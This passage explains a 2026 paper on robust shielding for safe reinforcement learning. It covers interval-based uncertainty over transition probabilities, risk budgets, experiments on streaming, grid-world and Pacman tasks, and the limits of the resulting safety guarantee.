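Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn the model before training starts and represent its uncertainty by computing, for each transition probability, an interval that is likely to contain the true value. Their shield gives the agent a risk budget, as in the 2025 method, but they assume that an adversary picks the worst probabilities within the intervals.

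The intervals get narrower with more data. If an action has caused no crashes in 10 trials, a 95% interval of this type still includes crash probabilities up to 31%. After 1,000 trials without a crash, the upper limit is about 0.4%. In a full model, each interval has to be wider than this, because all of them have to be right at the same time.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues tested the method on two versions of each of three tasks: media streaming, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state and set the overall confidence to 95%. For comparison, they built shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact.

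Those shields often failed to meet the safety requirement with few or moderately many samples, although their agents earned high rewards. The robust shields met it throughout. With little data, their agents earned lower rewards, and in one version of Pacman the intervals were at first so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. With more data, the rewards came close to those of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. Each result comes from three training runs with 15 test episodes, enough to detect large violations but not small ones.

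The guarantee is that the risk stays below the chosen limit if the intervals contain the true probabilities, which they do with 95% confidence. Samples alone cannot support this guarantee, because an event that has never occurred may still be possible. The designer also has to know which transitions are possible, or at least the smallest probability a possible transition can have. The samples in these experiments came from a simulator, where trying a dangerous action thousands of times does no harm. For a real drone, someone would have to collect the same data without crashing it.
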